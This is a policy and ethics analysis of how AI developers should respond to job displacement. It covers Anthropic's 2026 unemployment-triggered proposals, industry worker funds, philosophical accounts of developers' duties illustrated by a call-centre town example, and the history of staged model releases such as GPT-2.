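Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would expand training and offer wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, and investment accounts for every citizen. At around 10%, it would lengthen unemployment insurance automatically in every state and make monthly payments to people who had run out of benefits or could not find a first job. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the country would need new taxes and some lasting way of sharing income. Anthropic lists candidates, including universal basic income and taxes on AI use, but isn't ready to recommend any of them.

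The unemployment rate is a sensible trigger for income support during mass layoffs, but a poor one for addressing the damage visible so far. Even if all 1.5 million missing white-collar workers were unemployed and looking for work, they would raise the rate by less than one percentage point. Payments for people who can't find a first job would begin only when unemployment reached around 10%, so graduates who can't find work today would get none. Anthropic also asks governments to watch other signals, including wages and how many people have stopped looking for work.

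**Wage insurance** pays people who lose a job and then take a lower-paid one. It covers part of the difference in pay for a limited time, which gives an unemployed bookkeeper a reason to accept a lower salary now instead of holding out for the old one. The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Old wage | $60,000 a year |
| New wage | $45,000 a year |
| Share of the loss replaced | 50% |
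| Duration | 2 years |
| Payment per worker | $7,500 a year, $15,000 in all |
| Cost per 100,000 workers | $1.5 billion |

The government gets some of this back, because people who return to work sooner draw less unemployment benefit and pay more tax. Suppose each week saved is worth $450 in benefits and $175 in tax. The insurance then pays for itself if it brings the average worker back 24 weeks earlier, which is a lot to expect. A cap of $10,000 per worker would lower the figure to 16 weeks. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance did cover its own cost, but trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so it would be risky to budget as if it were free. It also doesn't help people who have no previous wage to insure.

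**Retention incentives** are tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. An earlier collection of policy ideas from Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who argues that the US tax code currently favours spending on equipment over spending on people. But companies can claim retention credits for workers they would have kept anyway. In another invented example, if a credit costs $5,000 per worker and four out of five would have stayed regardless, the government pays $25,000 for each job it saves. Anthropic acknowledges that credits can also prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. Companies paid to keep their current staff may also have fewer openings for beginners.

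**Universal capital accounts** would give everyone investments that grow with the economy. The federal government already opens accounts for children at birth, but these can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, and eventually to all working-age adults. It would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Those shares could act as a hedge, since they might rise in value for the same reason their owner lost a job. Anthropic says the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to only $1,225 in three years and about $3,400 in 18.

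Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to instead use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers bargain better when jobs are plentiful. An essay in Democracy Journal makes a related case against spending all such revenue on equal payments to everyone. Paid care work would suit some displaced workers much better than a small dividend, but a government would have to create a very large number of these jobs to offset a general fall in demand for labour.

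### What the companies have paid for

Research is the most developed part of what AI companies have done for workers. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts people's use of Claude by occupational task and records whether the model does the task for them or helps them do it. In September 2026, the company also outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline from the scenario in which those jobs are lost within four years. That scenario is useful for planning but is not a measurement. By the Burning Glass count, it would mean losing more than 6 million jobs, about four times the present shortfall.

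The June framework is advocacy, and would cost Anthropic nothing unless a government adopted it. But when Amodei published his essay on AI policy that month, Anthropic also committed $350 million of its own, about two days' revenue at its September rate. Of this, $200 million is for a research fund to pay for large trials and evaluations of promising policies. The rest is for a national fellowship programme in which early-career people would help spread AI's benefits to communities across the country. Fortune (2026) found few details about the research fund when Anthropic announced it.

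RAISE US has the largest private fund for workers. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched it in June with more than $500 million. Its main partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). By late October, Google, Apple, Walmart and others had brought the total above $735 million, spread over several years (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*). The group doesn't disclose individual donations, so outsiders can't tell how much came from AI developers.

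RAISE US plans to test apprenticeships, retraining and corporate incentives with employers and states, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It will judge the results by whether workers find and keep good jobs, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), which is a better test than counting how many people finish a course. But on the terms in the table, the whole $735 million would pay for wage insurance for only 49,000 people. Pilots can show what works, but only a government could afford to do it for millions. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will respond, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

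### Should companies that sell automation design the remedy?

A company that sells labour-saving software has a conflict of interest when it writes the plan for the workers it displaces, and several of Anthropic's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Taxpayers would fund the wage insurance. The retention credits would go to companies that adopt AI, which are Anthropic's customers. If millions of Americans held AI shares in their capital accounts, they would have a reason to vote against anything that lowered the share price.

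Other parts of the framework would cost Anthropic money. They include taxes on AI use as a possible source of revenue, and if unemployment reached 10%, the company would support government rules to slow the displacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. Many economists also favoured wage insurance and better unemployment benefits before Anthropic existed. The company's self-interest probably shows more in the timing, because the measures that would help AI companies are proposed for now, while the taxes are reserved for an emergency that may never arrive.

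The best reply to the objection is that AI companies have information that governments lack. A labour ministry can see that a firm has stopped hiring junior programmers, but not whether its senior programmers now give that work to a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed Anthropic's usage data to show that young workers' employment losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks. That pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved.

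The data are limited because they cover only one company's customers and rely on Claude itself to sort usage into automation and assistance. Amodei concedes that governments have data Anthropic lacks. Tax and payroll records, for instance, show what happens to workers after they leave a firm. Combining the two sources would be far more useful than using either alone.

But that is a reason for companies to share their data, and it doesn't give them a special claim to design the benefits. Anthropic's own framework asks governments to require AI companies to report how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce. With those reports, a labour department could set the terms of wage insurance itself and find out within a year or two whether the terms were right.

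## Why might AI developers owe society more than a safe product?

Where no law requires AI companies to report how AI affects workers, pay for retraining, or warn hospitals about an upcoming model, the case for doing so has to be a moral one. The most useful arguments come from philosophers who were writing about poverty, clothing factories and risky technology in general.

A product is safe, in the ordinary sense, if it does what its maker says and doesn't injure its users. Hardly anyone disputes that developers owe their customers that much. The disagreement is about what developers owe people who never bought the product and may be worse off because it works as intended.

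Suppose 3,000 of a town's 60,000 people work in call centres, and a frontier developer in another state plans to release a voice system in three months. In the developer's own trials, the system handled 80% of such calls as well as an experienced agent, at a tenth of the cost. The product is safe: it tells callers that it is an AI, protects their data and passes distressed callers to a person. If the call centres adopt it fully, about 2,400 people will lose their jobs, perhaps within a year, and it isn't obvious that the developer owes them anything.

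### Who has to put a bad situation right?

In political philosophy, "remedial responsibility" is a special obligation to put a bad situation right. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller tried to work out how to assign it to people or organisations. He thinks it is "morally intolerable" (quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks) to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so somebody has to be responsible for relieving it.

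Miller argues that someone can be responsible for relieving suffering because they caused it, are to blame for it, gained from it, are able to relieve it, or belong to the same community as the people who suffer. None of these connections always outweighs the others, and Miller gives no formula for weighing them.

A developer might owe society more than a safe product because it created the risk, profits from it or is able to help. It may also have known of the risk before anyone else, or have promised to help society prepare. Each of these reasons rests on a premise that someone could reject.

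Miller's theory doesn't fit the case perfectly. He wrote mainly about nations and about suffering that already exists, while the town's trouble hasn't started. If the developer would have to help repair the damage later, it has good reason to prevent that damage now, when prevention is cheaper. But if the call centres keep their staff, the prevention will have been unnecessary.

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that on Miller's theory a state could cause deprivation without having to remedy it, because another state has the stronger connection. In the town, the developer might likewise leave everything to the taxpayer, because the state government is better able to pay unemployment benefits. One reply is that whoever can act fastest need not bear the final cost. The government could pay the benefits this month and later recover some of the money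 through a tax on AI companies.

### Creating the risk

Call-centre companies, not the developer, will dismiss the workers, after clients ask for lower prices. Creating the risk therefore gives the developer a duty only if people can be responsible for harm they cause through other people's foreseeable choices. Most of us accept this in serious cases. A shopkeeper who sells petrol and matches to a man who has just threatened to burn down his neighbour's house is partly responsible if the man does it.

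The harm must also be one that its victims could reasonably complain about. When a good bakery opens, a worse one may close, and few people think the new baker owes the old one compensation. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model has a much clearer complaint. So the argument that developers have duties because they created the risk is stronger for cyberattacks or biological weapons than for displaced workers.

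Still, the town's case differs from the bakery's, because the old baker can look for work in a town whose economy is otherwise unchanged. If 2,400 people out of a labour force of perhaps 30,000 lose their jobs in a year, unemployment could rise by eight percentage points. Shops would lose customers and house prices would probably fall, which would also hurt people who never worked in a call centre. People put up with the losses from competition partly because they expect to gain from it on balance, and to find something else when they lose. That expectation is less reasonable when the losses are so sudden and concentrated.

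The developer might say that a rival will release a similar system in two months anyway, so holding back would save the workers only two months' wages. This matters to anyone who judges actions only by the difference they make, but it is a weaker excuse than it looks. If three developers each release a system because the other two would have done so, each can truthfully say that its own decision made little difference, even though together they caused all of the workers' losses.

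*Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young's 2005 essay on sweatshops, describes factory owners who make much the same excuse. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and many small factories near the bottom of such chains were barely solvent. Their owners said they couldn't pay workers more because competitors would undercut them. Young accepts that this pressure is often real, and sees it as a reason for governments to enforce common standards, so that less scrupulous employers can't undercut decent ones. By the same reasoning, a developer that blames its rivals has a reason to support rules that would bind them all.

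Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people look for whoever caused a harm through voluntary and informed action, and then blame or punish them. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to a process with unjust results shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper boycotting a brand doesn't change conditions in the factories.

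If the outcome is unjust, the call-centre operators, their clients and the developer would therefore all share responsibility for it. Structural injustice, in Young's sense, exists when institutions together put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance. One town's bad year may not meet that definition. A country would come much closer if many of its towns lost their main source of first jobs and its unemployment insurance excluded most of the young people affected.

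She also thinks that victims share the responsibility, because workers know things that nobody else does. Schemes to monitor factories often fail when they leave workers out. A developer that designed a retraining course without asking call-centre staff what they wanted would probably make the same mistake.

A responsibility that everyone shares can easily become one that nobody acts on. In the 2006 version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young suggests four considerations to help decide who should do what: people's power over the process, their privilege within it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act collectively. Frontier developers have a great deal of power and privilege, so they would have to do more than a call-centre manager. But these considerations don't determine how much money or how many months developers owe.

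### Knowing before anyone else

Someone who sees that a bridge has collapsed should warn approaching drivers, whoever damaged it. The premise is that people must share information others need to protect themselves if doing so is only a small burden, whether or not they caused the danger. It applies to job losses as well as to attacks.

In the town, the developer learns about the danger first. It has its trial results weeks or months before the call centres receive a price list, and the law doesn't require it to tell anyone. The WARN Act, a federal law of 1988, requires most American employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but an employer can't give notice of a decision it hasn't made yet.

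A warning can itself do harm. If the developer announces that 2,400 jobs will disappear and the call centres then keep most of their staff, some workers will have left good jobs for worse ones and some families will have sold their houses cheaply. The developer can reduce this danger by reporting how many calls the system handled, of what kind, how well and at what cost, and by not predicting layoffs, since it doesn't know what the employers will do. A college deciding whether to train another 200 call-centre workers could use the trial results without a forecast of layoffs. OpenAI's vague 2025 warning about cyber capability showed why such reports need detail.

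On the liability model, as Young explains, people can escape blame if they were excusably ignorant. If knowledge also brings duties, a developer has a reason not to test its system's effects. Ignorance should therefore count as an excuse only when finding out would have been difficult. A company that spent a fortune training a model but never ran a cheap trial of its effects on work can't claim that it had no way of knowing.

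### Being able to help, and whose job it is

Being able to help is the broadest of the five grounds. Its premise is that anyone who can prevent serious harm with modest sacrifice ought to do so, even if they had no part in causing it. Young describes and rejects the most extreme version, in which everyone must relieve suffering everywhere until they begin to suffer themselves. That version would require a developer with billions of dollars in revenue to keep paying indefinitely.

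This is the demandingness objection, and the town example partly supports it. At $15,000 per person, offering the wage insurance from the previous section to all 2,400 workers would cost $36 million. One developer could perhaps afford that for one town, but hundreds of towns have call centres, and the developer's next system may affect accountants.

An upper limit answers part of the objection. People can owe a reasonable share of the help without owing all of it, much as a citizen owes taxes but not everything she earns. A limit also leaves the developer free to choose between equally good uses of the money. But a duty that leaves this much choice doesn't determine what the workers in this town are entitled to.

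Another objection is that preparing society is a government's job. Governments can tax, compel and plan for a whole country, and voters can remove them. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), Onora O'Neill considers the common assumption that states are the primary agents of justice, which decide how to put principles of justice into practice through institutions. All others are secondary agents, who contribute mainly by doing what a just state requires. On this view, the developer should pay its taxes, obey employment law and leave the town to the state government.

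O'Neill points out that this arrangement has problems where states are unjust or weak. A weak state may want to protect its people but be unable to. The capabilities of companies and other organisations then matter, because some may be able to do what the state can't.

The United States is hardly a weak state in the sense that most concerns O'Neill, but even a strong state can lack the means to do a particular task. A state labour department that can run training courses may have no way to test an unreleased AI system, and so not know which courses to offer. O'Neill's reasoning would then support a limited duty for developers to supply what the government lacks, which in this case is mostly information. In a country with no unemployment insurance, the government would lack much more, and the developers' duty might be larger too.

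In *Agents of Justice*, a book chapter that borrows O'Neill's title, John Dryzek and Ana Tanasoca (2021) call her account incomplete because it overlooks the obstacles people meet when they apply abstract principles of justice in practice. The town has many such obstacles, since some workers would prefer cash, others would prefer a nursing course, and the mayor may want a new employer. Being able to pay for one of these doesn't give the developer the authority to choose among them. Whether companies have the standing to make such choices for the public is a large, separate question.

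### Profits and promises

Many people feel that a company that makes money from a change should help those who lose from it. The premise is that whoever gains from a process that harms others owes them something, even without any wrongdoing. Philosophers find this more convincing when the gain comes from an injustice, as when someone inherits stolen land, than when it comes from offering a better service.

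Even if the premise is true, parties other than the developer owe most of the debt in the town. Suppose each call-centre worker costs $40,000 a year, or $96 million for all 2,400 jobs. The AI system does the same work for $9.6 million, which the developer receives as revenue and must use to pay its own costs. The remaining $86.4 million goes to the call centres, the banks and airlines that hire them, and eventually perhaps the banks' customers. The $36 million of wage insurance would take nearly four years of the developer's revenue from the town, but less than half of what the others save in the first year.

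So the argument from profit supports taxing the gains, wherever they end up, better than it supports asking the developer to donate. The argument would support a larger payment from a developer with enough market power to charge half the old cost instead of a tenth.

A promise can create a duty where the other grounds are weak. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that, roughly, a promise binds people because they have deliberately led someone to count on them, knowing that person wanted the assurance. If the developer has publicly promised to publish a study of the effects on jobs before each major release, the town's college may have planned its courses around that study. The developer would then wrong the college by quietly dropping the study.

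OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", which is specific enough for outsiders to ask which public goods it has provided lately. Mission statements are usually vaguer. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would be hard to show that any single release broke that promise. Such public commitments have probably helped companies attract staff and earn some trust from officials, so the companies can't fairly dismiss them as meaningless later.

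Promises work better as an addition to the other grounds for a developer's obligations than as a substitute for them. A careful company that makes promises takes on obligations that a careless one avoids by making none. If promises were the only ground, the careless company would owe the town less in total, which would be odd.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Product safety protects customers, who at least chose to buy the product, but the call-centre workers had no such choice. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the claim that everyone has a right, other things being equal, not to have others put things like their health or property at risk. He then asks when other considerations override that right.

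Requiring everyone's permission for every risk won't work, because any one person could then stop their neighbours from driving through town or heating their houses with coal. Hansson also rejects relying on what people would agree to in a fair, imaginary negotiation, because reasonable people handle uncertainty differently and nobody has shown that they would agree.

Risk analysts usually add up the benefits and the risks and see which is larger. Hansson illustrates a problem with this method using a gas leak at a factory. The only competent repairman can fix the leak at once, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the method favours sending the repairman. Hansson doesn't claim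 that sending him would be wrong, but he thinks a rational person could refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the one man who bears nearly all the risk.

He rejects requiring only that a risk bring a greater benefit to somebody, because a company could then endanger one person to enrich another. He also rejects requiring a greater benefit for the very person at risk, because that would stop nearly all traffic. Instead, he considers whole systems in which people accept risks from each other. You put up with my driving, I put up with yours, and both of us are better off. People can also trade different risks, as when you live near a factory whose products I use and I live near one whose products you use. His own rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

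Hansson points out that this rule would still allow a society where one class lives in comfort while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that the people at risk must get a fair share of the advantages.

A call-centre worker probably gains from living in an economy that keeps adopting new technology. Her phone is cheap and her medicines are better partly because earlier inventions put other people out of work. That might satisfy Hansson's rule if it had no fairness clause. It's much harder to argue that she gets a fair share if her unemployment benefits run out within six months while most of the $86.4 million goes to companies elsewhere.

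Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and he doesn't define a fair share. Losing a job is also different from the damage to health or property that he mentions, though long unemployment often harms both. The biggest difficulty for a developer is that fairness depends on the whole social system, and the developer can't rewrite the state's unemployment law before a release in three months. It could support a better law, pay part of the cost until one exists, or release its AI system more slowly. If it does none of these, it is relying on the workers to bear a risk on terms they could reasonably reject.

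### New technology as an experiment on society

Nobody will know exactly how the voice system affects the town until people use it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Releasing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society, whether or not the company thinks of it that way.

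Doctors who experiment on patients need their informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this requirement can't simply carry over to technology. A company often can't identify everyone it will affect, and one person's refusal could deprive millions of a benefit. In addition, patients in a drug trial can learn roughly what might happen to them, but for a new technology that information may not exist yet. He therefore starts from the principles behind medical consent, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. From these he derives 16 conditions for a responsible experiment.

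Several of them would change how the developer treats the town. It could begin with one client and 200 jobs instead of 3,000, and measure how many people moved to other work. The call centre could keep its old phone system for six months in case the trial went badly. Workers would hear about the trial beforehand and have some say in how it ran. Vulnerable people, such as single parents with no savings, would get extra protection. If the trial did irreversible harm, someone would pay compensation.

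Other conditions are much harder to meet. Van de Poel wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, but no council or agency has the job of approving call-centre software. He also wants people to be able to withdraw, as patients can from a drug trial, but a worker can't leave the local labour market without moving house. Van de Poel treats the conditions as considerations that stronger reasons can override, rather than as a checklist. That makes them more realistic, but it also lets a company that wants to release its product decide that its reasons are strong enough.

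His idea that a technology gradually stops being experimental is also hard to apply to AI. A bridge of a familiar design isn't an experiment, because engineers have decades of experience with similar bridges. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so the experiment may never end. By the time the town has learned what one voice system does, its successor may be able to handle the complaints and sales calls that the first one passed to people.

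In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made a related proposal for how researchers and companies should behave while they are still developing something. The proposal has four parts. Anticipation means asking systematically what might happen, including things nobody intends. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions and interests. Inclusion means bringing in people who are not normally consulted. Responsiveness means changing the plan based on what the other three reveal.

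In the town, the developer would study which jobs the system could replace, and ask whether its staff believe retraining is easy mainly because it would be easy for them. It would talk to call-centre workers before setting the release date, and would then have to be willing to move that date.

Being willing to change the plan is the hardest part. Stilgoe and his colleagues tested their ideas on SPICE, a British project that planned to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, as a step towards learning whether particles could cool the planet. The public research council that funded the project made the balloon test conditional on an outside review. The scientists cancelled the test in 2012, citing a lack of rules for such experiments and concerns about a patent application. The council could insist on a review because it controlled the money, but a private developer can hold workshops, publish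 a thoughtful report and still release its system on the original date.

Van de Poel is more doubtful about anticipation, because he worries that it draws attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios and that surprises will happen anyway. He prefers to start small and learn. That suits the town well, because a trial with 200 jobs could reveal a lot and do limited damage. It is much less suitable when a model could help make a biological weapon, since one bad result could be catastrophic. For dangers like that, the developer has to do most of its learning before anyone outside gets access.

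### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case against such obligations in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for the New York Times. He argues that a company's executives are employees of its owners, and that if they spend its money on social causes, they spend what belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. In effect, they are collecting a tax and deciding how to use it without having been elected to do either.

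Friedman did accept limits on what companies could do. In a 1962 passage quoted by Elrick and Thies, he wrote that a business must stay within "the rules of the game" and compete without deception or fraud. The 1970 essay adds that executives must respect society's basic rules, both in law and in "ethical custom". He also accepted that a large employer may have good reason to pay for local amenities if they help it attract good staff. The voice system's developer employs nobody in the town, so even that reason doesn't apply.

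Friedman's best point is about democracy, and it applies to generous companies as much as to greedy ones. If the developer's chief executive decides that the town needs a coding academy, the town gets one person's idea of what is good for it. This is a reason not to choose for the town, but a developer can still tell it the truth by publishing its trial results, because the town then makes its own decisions.

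Friedman's argument is also weaker where the owners have agreed to something other than maximum profit. He allowed that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its managers should then pursue that purpose. Similarly, investors in a company whose charter commits it to the public benefit knew of that commitment when they invested. Finally, he assumed that the government sets adequate rules. If legislators are several years behind the technology, or if companies lobby to keep the rules weak, following the rules is much weaker evidence that a company has behaved well.

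Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, starts from similar ideas but is stricter. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, produces goods efficiently. Those conditions fail when a company can leave others to bear the harm from its pollution, hide what it knows from buyers or shut out competitors. In Heath's view, a company that profits from such failures abuses society's permission to pursue profit, even if a gap in the law allows it.

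On this view, a developer must not hide a security weakness in its model, because buyers then couldn't judge what they were paying for. It must not leave hospitals to bear the cost of attacks that its weak safeguards make easier. Heath also thinks companies should not oppose regulation meant to correct market failures, which is a stronger demand than any Friedman makes.

Yet Heath gives the displaced workers very little. They lose because another supplier offers the same service for less, which is how competition is supposed to work. He leaves the distribution of income mainly to the state, which is reasonable where taxes and benefits work well. But where they don't reach most unemployed people, the state isn't doing the job Heath assigns to it, and Hansson's question about whether the system is fair becomes harder to avoid.

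### Six duties

These arguments support six possible duties. Some are strict, meaning a developer must meet them whenever they apply. Others resemble what Immanuel Kant called imperfect duties, such as charity, where people must do something but can choose what, when and how much.

| Duty | In the town | Main grounds | Strict or flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Publish the trial results before release | Knowing first, creating the risk, any promise | Strict |
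| Measure | Test the effect on jobs in a small trial, then track it | Creating the risk, knowing first | Strict, with a choice of method |
| Give time | Leave months between the warning and full release | Creating the risk, lack of consent | Strict for grave harms, flexible otherwise |
| Help defenders and losers | Contribute to retraining or wage insurance | Being able to help, profit, any promise | Mostly flexible |
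| Accept outside checks | Let the labour department examine the trial | Lack of consent, creating the risk | Strict for grave harms |
| Not obstruct public action | Don't fight a layoff-notice law with misleading claims | Respect for the state's role, creating the risk | Strict |

The duties to warn and not to obstruct have the widest support. Friedman would object to a developer that told the town its system couldn't replace anyone when its own trials suggested otherwise, because that is deception. Heath, Hansson, Young and van de Poel would object too. They would disagree about a developer that said nothing. Friedman might see silence as ordinary commercial secrecy, while van de Poel thinks the subjects of an experiment must know about the experiment.

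They disagree most about who should compensate the workers who lose out. Friedman would have the developer pay only if the law requires it, the owners agreed to it or it is good for business. Heath would have the government pay. Hansson's rule requires that the workers get a fair share, whoever provides it. Young would want the developer, the banks, the call centres and the workers themselves to press together for better institutions, so a payment from one company would leave out much of what she asks for. A developer that partly accepts all these arguments could reasonably give some money and put more effort into supporting a public scheme.

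Developers have a stricter duty to help people defend against attacks that AI makes easier than to help those who lose business to AI. If a developer's model makes it easier to attack hospitals, helping them find and fix their weaknesses reduces a harm that the developer is making more likely. Hospitals also have a right not to be attacked, whereas call-centre operators have no right to keep their customers. The developer could still choose which hospitals to help first, since it couldn't reach them all.

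The duty to warn also has an exception. Publishing exactly how a model breaks into hospital computers would help attackers, so a developer should tell the defenders privately first and the public later, as security researchers usually do. No similar danger justifies keeping the call-centre trial secret. Publishing it might weaken the developer's bargaining position or alert a rival, but the harm would be commercial and usually small.

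Without outside checks, the public has only the developer's word that it has met its other duties. A company that measures its own effect on jobs can choose the most flattering measure, perhaps without noticing. Checks can also do harm if inspectors leak trade secrets or take far longer than the work requires. The duty to accept outside checks therefore depends on having a competent body to carry them out. Where none exists, the developer should at least keep its records in a form that such a body could examine later.

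The developer can oppose a bill without obstructing public action. It can argue in public that a six-month notice period would do more harm than good, and it may be right. But it shouldn't hide its trial results from the legislators who are deciding, or fund a campaign that claims no jobs are at risk. How much time it must give the public to act is harder to decide, because a long enough wait would slow the technology itself.

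In practice a frontier developer may never have heard of the town. It may sell a general-purpose model to a start-up, which builds the voice system and sells that to the call centres. The developer then knows what the model can do, the start-up knows who is buying, and the call centres know whom they plan to dismiss. Each can warn only about what it knows, so the town would need to hear from all three. The developer could make that more likely by contractually requiring any business that uses its model to replace large numbers of workers to give notice before it starts.

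## Do gradual release and early warning help society prepare?

Frontier developers already give society some time and some warning. They release steadily stronger models instead of waiting to release one very strong one, a practice OpenAI calls iterative deployment. They also publish part of what they learn from models they have not yet released.

The policy of gradual release depends on a claim about how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (public by March 2025) explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so people can learn from each system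 how to handle the next. A release shows the developer how people misuse the model in practice, gives institutions time to adjust and lets the public form views from experience. For example, a university can change its coursework when models can write a passable essay, before they can pass a whole degree.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI first tried releasing a model gradually in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any piece of text, but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It then published four versions of increasing size.

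| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by researchers at Cornell University, one of four research organisations that studied the full model before its release. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In its six-month review that August, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because the model's text was only slightly more convincing than the August version's.

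Comparing each model with the one before is reasonable for a single step. But if a developer makes only that comparison, many small changes can add up to a very large one without any step looking dangerous. The developer also needs to compare the newest model with what society could cope with when the series began.

The most useful lesson was that machine-written text is hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and thought this too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a website has a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so people will have written about five in six of the posts it flags. Many teachers who looked for such detectors after ChatGPT came out three years later had to discover this problem for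 themselves.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and produced versions for four ideologies. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

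The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study the model, and they used it well. There is much less evidence that schools, newspapers or governments prepared during that time. GPT-2 was also too weak to do much damage, so we can't learn from this episode whether staged release would contain a really dangerous model.

In a later statement, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an old view, in which developers treated weak models with outsized caution. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting its history. He seems right about the history, since OpenAI released the model in four steps and published the lessons, which looks very like iterative deployment. His other objection matters more today. He thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate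 danger, and such evidence tends to arrive after the harm.

### Does experience prepare people?

Staged release gradually gives more people access to one model, or releases larger versions of it over time, while iterative deployment releases successive models to the general public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the fullest case for iterative deployment in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He said a gradual transition would let people see the benefits and harms for themselves, and let governments write rules while the stakes were fairly low. He also wanted to avoid situations where the world had only one chance to get things right.

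Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases did too much harm, for example by "accelerating an unsafe race". He didn't explain how the company would know when that had happened.

ChatGPT probably did accelerate the AI race. *The Great AI Release*, a United Nations University essay, reports that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Google announced a rival chatbot within ten weeks, and investors learned that hundreds of millions of people wanted such a product. If a release gives society six more months of experience with current models but brings the next ones forward by six months, society has gained nothing. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. Some of the acceleration after ChatGPT would have come anyway, because several companies had similar models in their laboratories.

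ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people were using its products each week. This has given people a lot of experience with AI, but mostly with ordinary tasks. OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails doesn't discover that a related model can break into a hospital's computers. This may be one reason why Americans agree with Anthropic's staff about what AI can do today but expect much less of it by 2030 than the staff do.

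Institutions have adapted somewhat. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Other judges soon issued rules on the use of AI, yet the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since catalogued hundreds of similar incidents. The share of American school districts that had trained teachers about AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, according to surveys by the research organisation RAND. The European Union added rules for general-purpose models to a law it had drafted before ChatGPT existed. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

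These examples support Altman up to a point. The judges and the European legislators reacted to something they had seen, and they would probably have done less if OpenAI had only described it. But they reacted slowly, and mainly to the immediate problem. The UNU essay goes further and criticizes public release for moving faster than schools and regulators, but it offers no data. A proper test isn't possible because there is no similar country where nobody had released a chatbot.

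### Small steps can still come too fast

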